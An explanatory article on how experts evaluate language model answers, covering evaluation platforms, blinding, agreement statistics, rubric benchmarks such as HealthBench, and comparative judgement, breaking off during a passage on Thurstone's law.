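# Expert Human Evaluation of Language Model Answers: Scores, Comparisons and Corrections

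## What an evaluation platform shows, asks and records

In expert human evaluation of language models, people with professional training judge a model's answers to questions in their own field. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A pharmacist might judge a model's advice on a dose, or a lawyer might judge its draft of a contract clause. Companies that build models use these judgments to compare versions and find faults, and researchers use them to estimate how close a model's work comes to a professional's. An evaluation platform is the software that shows experts the answers and stores their judgments. Some platforms also recruit the experts.

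A reviewer can score an answer on its own, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria, usually with points attached) or on a Likert scale (a short ordered scale, such as 1 to 5). The reviewer can instead choose the better of two answers, which is called comparative judgement, or mark the faulty words in an answer and write a correction. All of these methods use query-response pairs, each made up of a question or task and one model answer to it.

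### Why experts have to read the answers

A computer can mark a multiple-choice exam because the exam has an answer key, but most of what professionals ask of a model has no key. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, sorted the questions that clinicians typed into a comparison site and found that only about a third resembled the fact recall of medical exams. The rest concerned treatment choices, particular cases, explanations for patients and paperwork. Even where an exam question is suitable, a model can pick the right option for a wrong reason and still be marked correct.

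In law, court results don't work as an answer key. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *JudgmentBench* that a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic, and a weak one can win because the law plainly favours that side. In finance, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) studied business briefs, the short company reports that analysts write for decision-makers, in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*. Nobody can easily write down the one correct brief, because there is no standard template, and how deep to go and what to leave out are matters of unwritten professional judgement.

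Some questions come close to having an answer key. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions on mouth cancer from a German clinical guideline and wrote a reference answer to each from the guideline's text. They still needed three reviewers with training in oral and facial surgery to check the models' answers, because a free-text answer can give the recommended treatment but omit half the conditions attached to it, or cite a source that does not exist.

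### One question's path through a platform

Suppose the question is "What dose of quellarin should an adult take?" Quellarin is a fictional drug, and its fictional guideline recommends 250 mg twice daily with food. Answer A has headings and a tidy list of side effects, but it contains the sentence "Take 500 mg twice daily with food." Answer B is plainer, two lines long, and gives the correct dose.

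A reviewer who scores answer A alone might give it 1 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 out of 5 for clarity. A reviewer who compares the two answers would choose B, unless A's better layout keeps them from noticing the doubled dose. A reviewer who corrects answer A would mark "500 mg", label it a dosing error and write "250 mg" beside it.

Researchers can choose the questions in advance or let the evaluators ask their own. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted the decisions that matter to patients from guidelines on blood-vessel disease and surgery, rewrote them in lay language, and fixed a list of 22 questions before putting any of them to a chatbot. On MedArena, clinicians ask their own questions. These are closer to daily use, but no two models answer quite the same set, whereas a fixed list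 gives every model the same test.

Next come the answers. Ling and colleagues typed each query into a fresh chat with no history and no extra instructions, and kept the formatting that each model produced. Zhong and colleagues did much the same and kept the first complete answer. One answer is a thin sample of a system that may answer differently the next time, so Vollmer and colleagues put each of their 50 questions to six models three times and counted the result as 900 query-response pairs. (The term is not quite settled: Ling and colleagues use it for a query with all its candidate answers, which makes their counts smaller than they would be under the one-answer definition.)

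The platform then hides where each answer came from, a step called blinding. John Snow Labs' *LLM Evaluation & Comparison*, the documentation of a commercial annotation product, describes the usual method. The software gives answers neutral labels such as "Response A", shuffles their order for each task, and hides from reviewers which provider each answer is linked to. Zhong and colleagues also deleted brand names and stray formatting characters from the text. Style is harder to remove. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) scrubbed the file names but did not change the work itself, and they concede that reviewers may still have recognised some models. OpenAI's models favoured em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

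*Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), a free platform built mainly for judging translations, offers three ways to decide which reviewer sees which answer. The organiser can assign particular items to particular people in advance, which gives control but fails when someone drops out. All reviewers can draw at random from a common pool, which is fast, though a harsh reviewer may by chance see one model more than the others. Or the software can steer reviewers towards the models currently ahead, which finds the best model sooner but leaves less evidence about the weaker ones. Reviewers often practise together before the real work begins. Vollmer and colleagues had theirs rate ten pilot answers jointly and discuss the differences.

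Zouhar and Kocmi also separate the interface (the screen a reviewer works on) from the protocol (the rules and scales of the judgement). The survey page that Ling and colleagues built shows both. The query is at the top, with three answers labelled A, B and C side by side below it. The reviewer votes for the best answer on content, on format and overall, and can choose "All about the same" for any of these votes. Two text boxes follow, one for what the reviewer liked in the preferred answer and one for what would improve it. Finally, the reviewer indicates whether the query resembles their own work. The 411 finance professionals who took part were each given ten randomly chosen queries and paid $15, and most finished in 20 to 30 minutes.

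Evaluators often write little or nothing in optional or open text boxes. Of the comments on improvements, 9.5% were blank and another 23% had five words or fewer. On MedArena, where giving a reason is optional, clinicians gave one with 153 of 1,571 votes. Platform operators who want reasons have to require them and pay evaluators for the time.

Reviewers will disagree about some answers, and the organiser has to decide whether and how to settle these conflicts, a process called adjudication. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, two vascular surgeons scored every answer independently, and a senior surgeon with more than 20 years of experience then set the final scores. They calculated agreement from the two original sets of scores, because adjudication leaves only one set. Ling and colleagues did not require disagreements to be settled. In their pilot round, one answer received more than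 60% of the overall votes on only 25 of 101 queries, and they interpreted part of the remaining spread as real differences in how professionals frame a task.

The last step is the export, the file that analysts work from. On Pearmut, reviewers can redo a judgement without erasing the earlier one. Organisers must take a deliberate step to see results, so that they aren't tempted to change the campaign midway because of an early lead.

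### What a good record holds

The export's usefulness depends on which fields it includes. A full record for answer A to the quellarin question, from one reviewer who gave all three kinds of verdict, might look like this.

| Field | Entry for answer A | Use to an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Question and context shown | "What dose of quellarin should an adult take?"; no patient history | The right dose may depend on facts the reviewer never saw |
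| Answer and hidden model version | Full text; model name, version, date of the query | A provider can change a model and keep its name |
| Screen position | Left | Reveals a habit of choosing one side |
| Reviewer and credentials | Reviewer 17, hospital pharmacist, licence checked | Separates specialists from neighbours in the field |
| Guideline version | Quellarin guideline, March 2026 | Recommended doses change |
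| Score or choice | Accuracy 1 of 5, clarity 5 of 5; prefers B | The verdict itself |
| Marked span | "500 mg", dosing error, severe | Locates the fault |
| Corrected text | "250 mg" | Gives a better answer to set beside the original |
| Reason | "Twice the recommended dose" | Explains the low score |
| Time taken | 140 seconds | Exposes verdicts given without reading |
| Skips | None | Shows which items reviewers avoided |

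Missing fields limit what a study can conclude. Zhong and colleagues did not keep the exact time of each answer or screenshots of the menu where they selected the model, and they could not verify which model a public website was running under a given label, so they do not treat their results as facts about particular models. Ling and colleagues found that preferences shifted between their two survey rounds, but they could only suggest that the mix of queries, or perhaps the models, had changed. The guideline that Vollmer and colleagues used dates from March 2021, and their first answers date from late 2025. Without a record of the guideline's version, nobody could later tell a wrong answer from one that followed newer advice.

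Coding a choice as a number can also lose information. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a set of 128,287 comparisons from a public site, scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. It also gives 0 when the two answers were judged equally bad. An analyst who sees only the 0 cannot tell whether an answer lost to a good one or both were bad.

Common software records part of the list. HumanSignal's *Label Studio Task Format* describes the file produced by Label Studio, a widely used annotation program. The file includes the reviewer's ID, the seconds spent, timestamps, the labels, whether the reviewer skipped the item and, in the paid edition, whether a second person accepted the work. It has no standard fields for credentials, guideline version or screen position, so a team that wants them has to add them. Exports from the free edition contain skipped items, which an analyst may mistakenly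 count as verdicts.

### Three kinds of platform

Public comparison sites let anyone vote. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes, and then sees the models' names, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Votes cast by people who already know the names do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns pairwise choices into a strength score for each language model. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking. The site publishes part of its data, with prompts, outcomes and model pairings, but withholds full conversations.

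Arena does not ask its voters for qualifications, and its developers consider the voters' variety a strength. MedArena uses the same design but only lets clinicians vote. They sign in through Doximity, a professional network for doctors, or with the identification number that the United States issues to healthcare providers. Clinicians elsewhere have to submit credentials, but the site does not verify them. This restriction limits the number of votes MedArena can collect. It gathered 1,571 votes from 357 people between March and November 2025.

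Private expert panels choose and pay their reviewers. For GDPval, for example, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited experts with at least four years in their occupation, and 14 on average, and put them through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Professionals from the relevant occupation graded the work. They received a request with its reference files, ranked unlabelled pieces of work and justified the ranking in writing. One comparison took more than an hour on average, whereas Ling and colleagues planned for under five minutes per query. These are different kinds of reading, and a count of "expert judgements" that treats them alike will mislead. Panels are also expensive. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' time behind the verdicts on 30 legal tasks at about $48,500.

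General annotation software, such as Label Studio, supplies the screens and storage but leaves the design to the user. HumanSignal's tutorial *How to Compare Two AI Models with Label Studio* builds a page with two answers, a choice of winner or tie, a rating from 1 to 5 and a box for notes. The page shows each model's name above its answer and always puts the same model on the left. The analysis script reads only the latest annotation of each item, so a second reviewer's verdict would silently replace the first. This does no harm in a demonstration with 20 questions about science in films, but a hospital that copied the template would have no blinding and no way to measure agreement between reviewers.

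### Measuring agreement between reviewers

If two pharmacists reach opposite verdicts on the quellarin answers, at least one of them has judged their quality poorly. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which reviewers give the same verdict on the same item, and four statistics are commonly used to measure it.

Percentage agreement, the simplest measure of agreement between reviewers, is the number of items with identical verdicts divided by the total. Its weakness is that two reviewers who approve everything without reading it agree 100% of the time.

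Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Chance agreement is how often two reviewers' verdicts would match if each reviewer assigned verdicts at random, using each verdict as often as they actually did. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 answers as safe or unsafe, first in a batch where nearly all the answers are safe and then in a mixed batch.

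| | Mostly safe batch | Mixed batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers: safe | 94 | 50 |
| Both reviewers: unsafe | 1 | 45 |
| Only the first reviewer: safe | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second reviewer: safe | 2 | 2 |
| Percentage agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Chance agreement | 93.24% | 50.12% |
| Kappa | 0.26 | 0.90 |

In the mostly safe batch, the first reviewer called 97 answers safe and the second called 96 safe. If they had assigned verdicts at random at those rates, they would have agreed on "safe" for 0.97 × 0.96 = 93.12% of answers and on "unsafe" for 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.12%, or 93.24% in total. They actually agreed on 95%, which is 1.76 percentage points above chance out of a possible 6.76, so kappa is 1.76 ÷ 6.76, or about 0.26. In the mixed batch, chance agreement is only 50.12%, so the same five disagreements give a kappa of 0.90.

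If the purpose is to catch unsafe answers, the low kappa is more useful than the 95% agreement because it reflects a real difference between the batches. In the first batch, at least one reviewer called six answers unsafe, and the reviewers agreed on one of the six. In the mixed batch, they agreed on 45 of the 50 answers that at least one of them called unsafe. However, the first batch has so few unsafe answers that one changed verdict would change its kappa substantially.

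In the vascular surgery study by Zhong and colleagues, two surgeons rated 110 chatbot answers for agreement with guidelines, from 0 (misleading) through 1 (partly in line) to 2 (in line and properly qualified). They gave identical scores to 98.2% of the answers, yet their quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.491. This form of kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Kappa was low because the scores were lopsided, with 107 of the 110 answers holding the top score after adjudication. On a checklist of visible source information, such as authorship and date, the surgeons agreed exactly on fewer answers (89.1%) but reached a kappa of 0.898.

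The kappa of 0.491 depends on very few answers. An exact agreement of 98.2% means two disagreements in 110. Kappa comes to 0.491 if both surgeons gave one answer a 1 and each gave a 1 to one further answer that the other had passed. If they had both passed the shared answer too, exact agreement would still be 98.2%, but kappa would be just below zero. The study's 95% confidence interval is correspondingly wide, running from slightly below zero to 1. Zhong and colleagues sensibly conclude that scores bunched this tightly cannot establish whether the answers are safe. A study in this position does best to publish the full count of verdicts, as theirs does, or to add answers with known faults so that reviewers have more opportunity to disagree.

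Kappa in its basic form needs two reviewers who have both judged every item. Many platforms cannot offer that; in the finance surveys each query drew between 3 and 11 reviewers. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of reviewers, tolerates missing verdicts and works for categories, ranks or numerical scores:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, "disagreement" is the squared difference between two scores, and for categories it is whether two labels differ. Lopsided categories can lower alpha too, and on the mostly safe batch it also comes to about 0.26.

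The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves:

ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between reviewers + leftover noise)

This version of the ICC measures absolute agreement, so it falls if one reviewer always scores a point lower than a colleague. Another version measures only consistency and is unaffected by such a constant gap. Zhong and colleagues report the absolute version for a single reviewer, written ICC(A,1). It was 0.940 for DISCERN, a questionnaire on the quality of health information with totals from 16 to 80, and 0.830 for EQIP, a 20-item checklist. The ICC also falls when all the answers are about equally good, because the variance between answers shrinks while the reviewers' noise does not.

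Some papers report the ICC for the average of several reviewers' scores, which is higher than the ICC for a single reviewer. Suppose differences between answers contribute a variance of 1 and each reviewer's independent error adds another 1. A single reviewer's ICC is then 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.50. Averaging three reviewers' scores keeps the variance between answers at 1 but cuts the error variance to a third, because the reviewers' errors partly cancel, so the ICC rises to 1 ÷ (1 + ⅓) = 0.75. That figure describes the panel's average score, so a hospital that plans to rely on one pharmacist should use the single-reviewer figure of 0.50.

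Averaging reviewers' scores cancels only the errors they make independently. Vollmer and colleagues compared models that could look up the mouth cancer guideline with the same models without it, and removed the citations to hide which was which. The reviewers' scores reached an ICC of 0.965, but when asked to guess whether each answer had drawn on the guideline, the reviewers were right 98.5% of the time. One system with guideline access averaged 3.80 out of 5 in the first round of scoring and 4.78 in the second, a rise that Vollmer and colleagues consider consistent with the reviewers' expectations. If three reviewers share an expectation, averaging their scores does not remove its effect, which shows up as agreement in the ICC.

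## The case for scoring each answer against stated criteria

A pharmacist who scores an answer about quellarin 2 out of 5 may be reacting to a wrong dose, a missing warning or a clumsy layout, and the number doesn't show which. Supporters of stated criteria want the reviewer to make smaller judgements, such as whether the answer gives the recommended dose and whether it tells the patient to take the drug with food. A second pharmacist can then check each judgement, and the model's developer can see what went wrong. The reviewer also judges each answer against the criteria rather than against another answer, so two answers that give a dangerous dose both fail, whereas a reviewer who can only choose between them would still have to pick one as better.

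Criteria also stay useful after the answers that prompted them are out of date. Physicians can write a weighted list of criteria once, and a model grader (a language model that scores answers in a reviewer's place) can apply it to any number of new answers (Dixit and Hosseini, *Are We Grading Properly?*, 2026). OpenAI has built much of its health testing on this idea. According to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers for the company, and their feedback becomes rubrics for measuring later models.

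### From one rating to a list of yes/no questions

The simplest written standard is a single Likert scale. Likert scales and rubrics that researchers devise for their own studies are the most common methods in health care, according to *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a review of published evaluations. In some of those evaluations, reviewers interpreted the same criterion differently or struggled to distinguish adjacent points on the scale.

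Rating an answer on several dimensions helps show where it is at fault. In *Benchmark evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a study of headache care, reviewers rated each answer from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, with a written description for every level. Such descriptions are hard to write well. For diagnostic accuracy, level 3 meant about equally accurate and inaccurate, and level 4 meant more than 75% accurate, so a reviewer who thought an answer was 65% accurate had no obvious level to choose.

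Descriptions of score levels work better when they refer to consequences. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which covers mental health advice, uses one scale for the severity of harm and another for its likelihood. The lowest score on the severity scale is for answers likely to lead to death or irreversible harm, such as those that give lethal dosages, and level 4 is for minor omissions that might waste a user's time. The likelihood scale uses percentage bands. A reviewer can therefore record that an answer is dangerous but that few people would act on it, which a single rating would not show clearly.

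Likert scales can produce good agreement. In the mouth cancer study by Vollmer and colleagues, the average of three reviewers' scores had an ICC of 0.959 for accuracy but only 0.737 for clarity. If the reviewers' errors were independent, a single reviewer's scores would have an ICC of about 0.89 for accuracy and 0.48 for clarity. Reviewers can largely settle whether an answer is accurate by checking it against a clinical guideline, but they have no comparable standard for clarity. Advocates of finer criteria therefore try to give reviewers something definite to check on every point.

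Scoring against stated criteria usually means asking yes/no questions. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of long clinical answers, collapsed a five-point scale to three points because options like "partially agree" added variability and nothing of value. The study also tested having experts judge each sentence separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods, describes a wider shift from Likert scales to yes/no checks, and in some systems to separate lists of credits and deductions. Separate lists let an analyst distinguish a correct answer that lost points for an error from a wrong answer that earned partial credit.

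Criteria can be specific to one question. ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions, has 931 yes/no criteria, or about 14 per question, according to *Autorubric* (2026). AI researchers wrote the criteria and gave each a weight from 1, for an optional detail, to 3, for a core finding. An answer's score is the combined weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight.

### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

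The best-known example of the method is HealthBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method) that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 health conversations, some with patients and some with clinicians, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI generated some of the conversations artificially and took others from sessions in which people probed models for weaknesses. The physicians wrote 48,562 distinct criteria for judging the replies.

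Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and never zero. Positive points reward something the reply should contain, and negative points penalise something it should not. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the reply has the fault. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, gives the scoring rule:

score for one conversation = sum of points for all criteria met ÷ sum of all positive points available

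Suppose a rubric for the quellarin question has four criteria, and a new answer reads: "Take 250 mg twice daily. Ask a pharmacist if you use other medicines. If you miss a dose, make it up later."

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 250 mg twice daily | +10 | Yes |
| Says to take it with food | +5 | No |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about other medicines | +5 | Yes |
| Encourages doubling up after a missed dose | −8 | Yes |

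The answer earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points. The positive points available are 10 + 5 + 5 = 20, so the score is 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35. A second reviewer might decide that "make it up later" doesn't encourage anyone to double up. Without the penalty, the score is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. The record shows exactly which sentence the reviewers need to discuss, although a 0.40 change from one yes/no decision looks bad for the method's reliability. If they had instead given the answer a 2 and a 4 on a Likert scale, they would first have to work out what they disagreed about.

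An answer that met only the penalty criterion would score −8 ÷ 20 = −0.4. HealthBench keeps negative scores for single conversations and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1, so a harmful reply lowers the average more than a useless one. LiveMedBench, a later medical benchmark, limits each case's score before averaging, so a dangerous reply with a negative total lowers the average no more than an empty one.

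HealthBench also labels each criterion by the skill it tests, so developers can calculate a separate score for each skill. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria and accuracy for 33%. Another 16% concern awareness of context, such as noticing that a question can't be answered safely without more information. Communication and following instructions make up the rest. The separate scores might show that a model with a middling overall score gives medically accurate answers but rarely requests missing information.

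### What HealthBench Professional changed

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers work that clinicians do themselves, such as deciding on treatment, writing notes and looking up evidence. Its developers selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians, each task went through three phases. One physician held the conversation with a model, wrote the rubric and rated the model's answer from 1 to 7. Another independently reviewed the task's realism and difficulty and the rubric's quality. A final round of adjudication resolved ambiguities and confirmed that the content was clinically accurate. At least three physicians considered each task.

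This process guards against a weakness of single-author rubrics, which can turn one person's habits into the standard for everyone else. The scores still don't measure ordinary performance, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that half of a model's everyday answers are poor. About a third of the tasks come from doctors who were trying to make models fail, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

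OpenAI also adjusts scores for length. A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, so a model can raise its score by writing more without becoming more useful. To estimate the effect, OpenAI ran several models at different verbosity settings. Under the resulting rule, given in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), an answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On HealthBench Professional, every further 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. For the original HealthBench, the rate is 2.99 points per 500 characters.

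The length correction can reverse a ranking. Among five OpenAI models in the system card, GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score on the original HealthBench, at 64.2. Its answers averaged 4,222 characters, and after the adjustment it came last, with 50.9. GPT-5.4 had the lowest raw score, 55.7, but its answers were about half as long and its adjusted score was 54.0. The rule is crude, because a 4,000-character answer on HealthBench Professional loses 5.88 points whether the clinician wanted a full discharge summary or a single dose. Still, the raw scores had favoured a model for writing more, and this was not apparent from the published criteria.

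### Google's comparison of rating scales and yes/no questions

HealthBench never compares yes/no criteria with rating scales, so it doesn't show that yes/no criteria work better. *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (Mallinar, Faranesh and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google, compares the two formats on questions about metabolic health, which includes diabetes, heart disease and obesity. The answers drew on personal data such as blood tests and readings from wearable devices.

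The team began with questions that reviewers answered on Likert scales or in free text, and broke them down step by step into narrower yes/no questions. For example, a scale for how well an answer uses the patient's data might become a series of questions about whether it mentions blood sugar, blood pressure and cholesterol. The resulting list was far too long for people to complete, and many of its questions were irrelevant to a given answer. Three medical experts therefore decided by majority vote which questions were relevant to each case. In a second version, Google's Gemini model selected the questions instead.

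Reviewers agreed significantly more, as measured by the ICC, when they answered yes/no questions than when they used Likert scales. This held for both experts and people without medical training. The filtered lists also took about half as long to complete as the Likert questions. Metwally and McDuff (2025), who worked on the study, reported a saving of over 50% in a blog post. This is the most practical argument for the format, since experts' time is usually the largest cost.

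Gemini's filtering matched the experts' view of relevance only 77% of the time, yet it improved ICC as much as the experts' own filtering did. That is reassuring about agreement but less so about validity, because if the filter wrongly removes a question about kidney function, all the reviewers will miss the kidney problem and the ICC will not fall.

The researchers also tested whether worse answers got lower scores in each format. They took data from 141 people with conditions such as diabetes or high cholesterol and had a model answer health questions about each person twice. The first time, the model received the full data. The second time, the researchers withheld key test results and told the model not to use personal data. Yes/no scores were consistently lower for the second answer, while the drop in Likert scores was smaller and not reliable.

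An automated rater produced these scores, so the experiment doesn't show that physicians using a Likert scale would have missed the difference. The test also suits the yes/no questions unusually well, because many of them concern the use of personal data and an answer that ignores such data will almost certainly fail them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), who built a later Google system called RubricsTree, think the method applies only to checking how well an answer covers the user's data, not to open-ended health questions in general. The gains in agreement and speed are good evidence for using the yes/no format for that purpose.

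### Halo effects, weights and wording

A common objection to rating several dimensions is the halo effect, in which a reviewer's overall impression influences the ratings of separate qualities. For example, a reviewer who likes the neat layout of Answer A to the quellarin question may also rate its accuracy more generously. The six ratings in the headache study might then amount to one impression recorded six times. Narrow questions are less prone to this, because how much a reviewer likes an answer hardly affects their judgment of whether it contains "250 mg". Google's results are consistent with this argument but don't prove it, since a halo effect shared by all reviewers would also raise their agreement.

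A different complaint concerns the weights. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *GAPS*, a benchmark with criteria drawn from clinical guidelines, that HealthBench's physicians set points without a transparent reason for ranking one item above another. The choice of points can greatly change a score. If the penalty in the quellarin example were −2 instead of −8, the same answer would score 0.65 instead of 0.35. Zhang and colleagues avoid manual weights by arranging more than 100 yes/no checks in a tree and dividing the weight equally at each branch. But then a check's importance depends on how many others share its branch. One of ten checks on a branch counts half as much as one of five on an equally weighted branch.

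Any scoring method requires someone to decide what matters most. A published rubric lets a critic change the weights, recalculate every score and check whether the conclusion still holds. A physician who gives an answer an overall 3 out of 5 also weighs accuracy against clarity, but nobody can inspect or change those weights.

The wording of criteria also affects scores. Some criteria give full points if an answer does "at least one of the following", and others require "all of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split both kinds in HealthBench Professional into separate criteria, divided the points equally among them and had the same grader rescore the same answers. Splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points out of 100 in the conversations that contained them. Splitting the "all" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points in the affected conversations, because answers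 could earn partial credit.

Across the whole benchmark, these effects partly cancelled out. When Dixit and Hosseini split every bundle and had the same grader score all six models, scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and the grader, and the models' ranking stayed the same. They point out that the original wording may be what the physician intended. For example, if a patient with chest pain should either call an ambulance or go straight to a hospital, an answer that recommends either deserves full marks.

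The choice of grader also affects the score. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60 on HealthBench in the original paper but about 0.51 when Inspect Evals tested it on 250 of the conversations with a different model grader. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on clinical models, one grader was more lenient than HealthBench's usual grader on criteria specific to a question and stricter on the general ones. A score of 0.60 is therefore an absolute level only for a particular rubric, wording and grader, and a hospital that sets a pass mark has to keep all three constant.

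### Errors that no criterion anticipates

The most serious objection is that a rubric can only measure what its author thought of. Farrow, Li and colleagues tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* (September 2026) by planting hallucinations (plausible but false statements by a model) in medical answers and checking whether the rubric scores fell.

In one study, o3 answered questions from three medical benchmarks. Two other models identified which of 13 types of error could fit each answer, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care. Another model inserted one error and left the rest of the answer unchanged. Automated checks then confirmed that the error was present and could plausibly affect the patient's care. Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers, with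 two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of these reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. A model grader then scored the original and altered answers separately with the benchmark's own rubric.

| Benchmark | Criteria per question | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 11.5 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
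| LiveMedBench | about 6 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 2.2 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

On all three benchmarks, the most common result was no change in score. Even the 31.1% for HealthBench probably overstates how well the rubrics detect errors. In 11.2% of pairs, the answer with the planted error scored higher, perhaps because the grader was inconsistent or the new text happened to satisfy a criterion. Some of the apparent successes must also be due to this kind of chance.

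HealthBench Professional did worst despite its careful adjudication. Having three physicians check a criterion makes it more likely to be correct but doesn't add criteria for other mistakes, and with about two criteria per question, most of an answer goes unexamined. Adding criteria helps only if they are specific enough, since Farrow and colleagues found that a criterion has to mention the particular fact that the error changes.

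The results by type of error support this. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher in 72.8% of pairs where the planted error told a patient to wait instead of seeking urgent care, and in 60.5% of pairs with a wrong treatment. It scored higher in only 19.9% of pairs with a wrong dose and 15.8% of pairs with a wrong numerical threshold, such as a blood pressure target. A physician who writes a rubric about chest pain will naturally include "tells the patient to seek emergency care", but can't foresee every number that a model might get wrong. The clinical reviewers all agreed that dose and threshold errors could change a patient's care, so the errors missed by the rubrics were not trivial.

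The study is limited because its errors were artificial and nobody had verified that the original answers were free of mistakes. Two other model graders gave similar results on HealthBench, but no physicians applied the rubrics. A pharmacist reading a whole answer might well notice a hundredfold overdose that a model grader, checking one criterion at a time, would miss. But a strict list of criteria would give even the pharmacist nowhere to record the error.

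One reply is to add general criteria, such as "contains no false medical statements". The clinicians' rubric in *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mental health conversations, combines items for specific areas with general ones. General items cover more ground, but they again depend on the reviewer's own knowledge, and in the study by Farrow and colleagues they were worse than question-specific criteria at distinguishing sound answers from altered ones.

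Naming the type of error works better. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each of their 13 types, the grader caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors. It also often marked real studies as invented, especially recent ones missing from its training data. A human reviewer with access to a medical database could avoid many of those false alarms, but would take longer.

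Farrow and colleagues also had a model break each answer into separate claims and search for evidence on each one. They applied this to 380 HealthBench pairs in which both versions had the same rubric score. The model listed the planted error among the claims to check in 88.7% of these pairs, and the search found no support for it in 87.5% of those, so the method caught about 78% of the errors. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and without expert review nobody knows how many of those flags were correct. A hospital could use such a search to decide which sentences an expert should read closely, but not to fail answers automatically.

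Expert reviewers can cover the whole answer by judging every sentence, as in *CQA-Eval*, so they can catch false statements that a rubric's author didn't expect. In *CQA-Eval*, a single incorrect sentence makes the whole answer count as incorrect. This rule is severe, since a wrong publication date fails an answer just as a wrong dose does. Judging each sentence also can't detect a warning that the answer should have included. Criteria written in advance are good at catching such omissions, so the two methods complement each other.

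A platform could add a final criterion, "contains a serious error not listed above", with a penalty and a compulsory explanation. An open comment field would be easier to add, but it wouldn't change the score, and the short or empty comments in the finance surveys show that many reviewers would skip it. Reviewers will sometimes disagree about which errors are serious, so they will apply this criterion less consistently than the others, but an auditor can check each decision against its explanation. The developers can then turn recurring explanations into new criteria, much as OpenAI does with its physicians' feedback. Each revision changes the test, so they also need to keep the old answers and rescore them before comparing a new model with its predecessors.

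## The case for asking which of two answers is better

In comparative judgement, the reviewer says only which of two answers is better overall, and decides what counts as better. A pharmacist comparing two answers about quellarin can therefore reject the one with the doubled dose even if nobody wrote a criterion about doses. Supporters argue that people compare two things more consistently than they score them, and that experts recognise good work without being able to list everything that makes it good.

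### From handwriting samples to language models

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. He started from the fact that a person's impression of the same specimen changes from one occasion to the next. If specimen A is slightly better than B, these fluctuations will often put B ahead, but they rarely will if A is far better. The proportion of judgements in favour of A therefore indicates how far apart the two are, and a researcher can use such proportions to build a numerical scale without asking judges for numerical scores.

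In the simplest version of the law, impressions of every specimen vary independently and by the same amount. The distance between two specimens is then √2 times the z-score for the proportion of judgments favoring one of them. If 70% favor one, the z-score is 0.52 and the distance is 0.52 × 1.41, or about 0.74 units. One unit is the standard deviation of impressions of a single specimen. If the judges all agree, we learn only that the gap is large.

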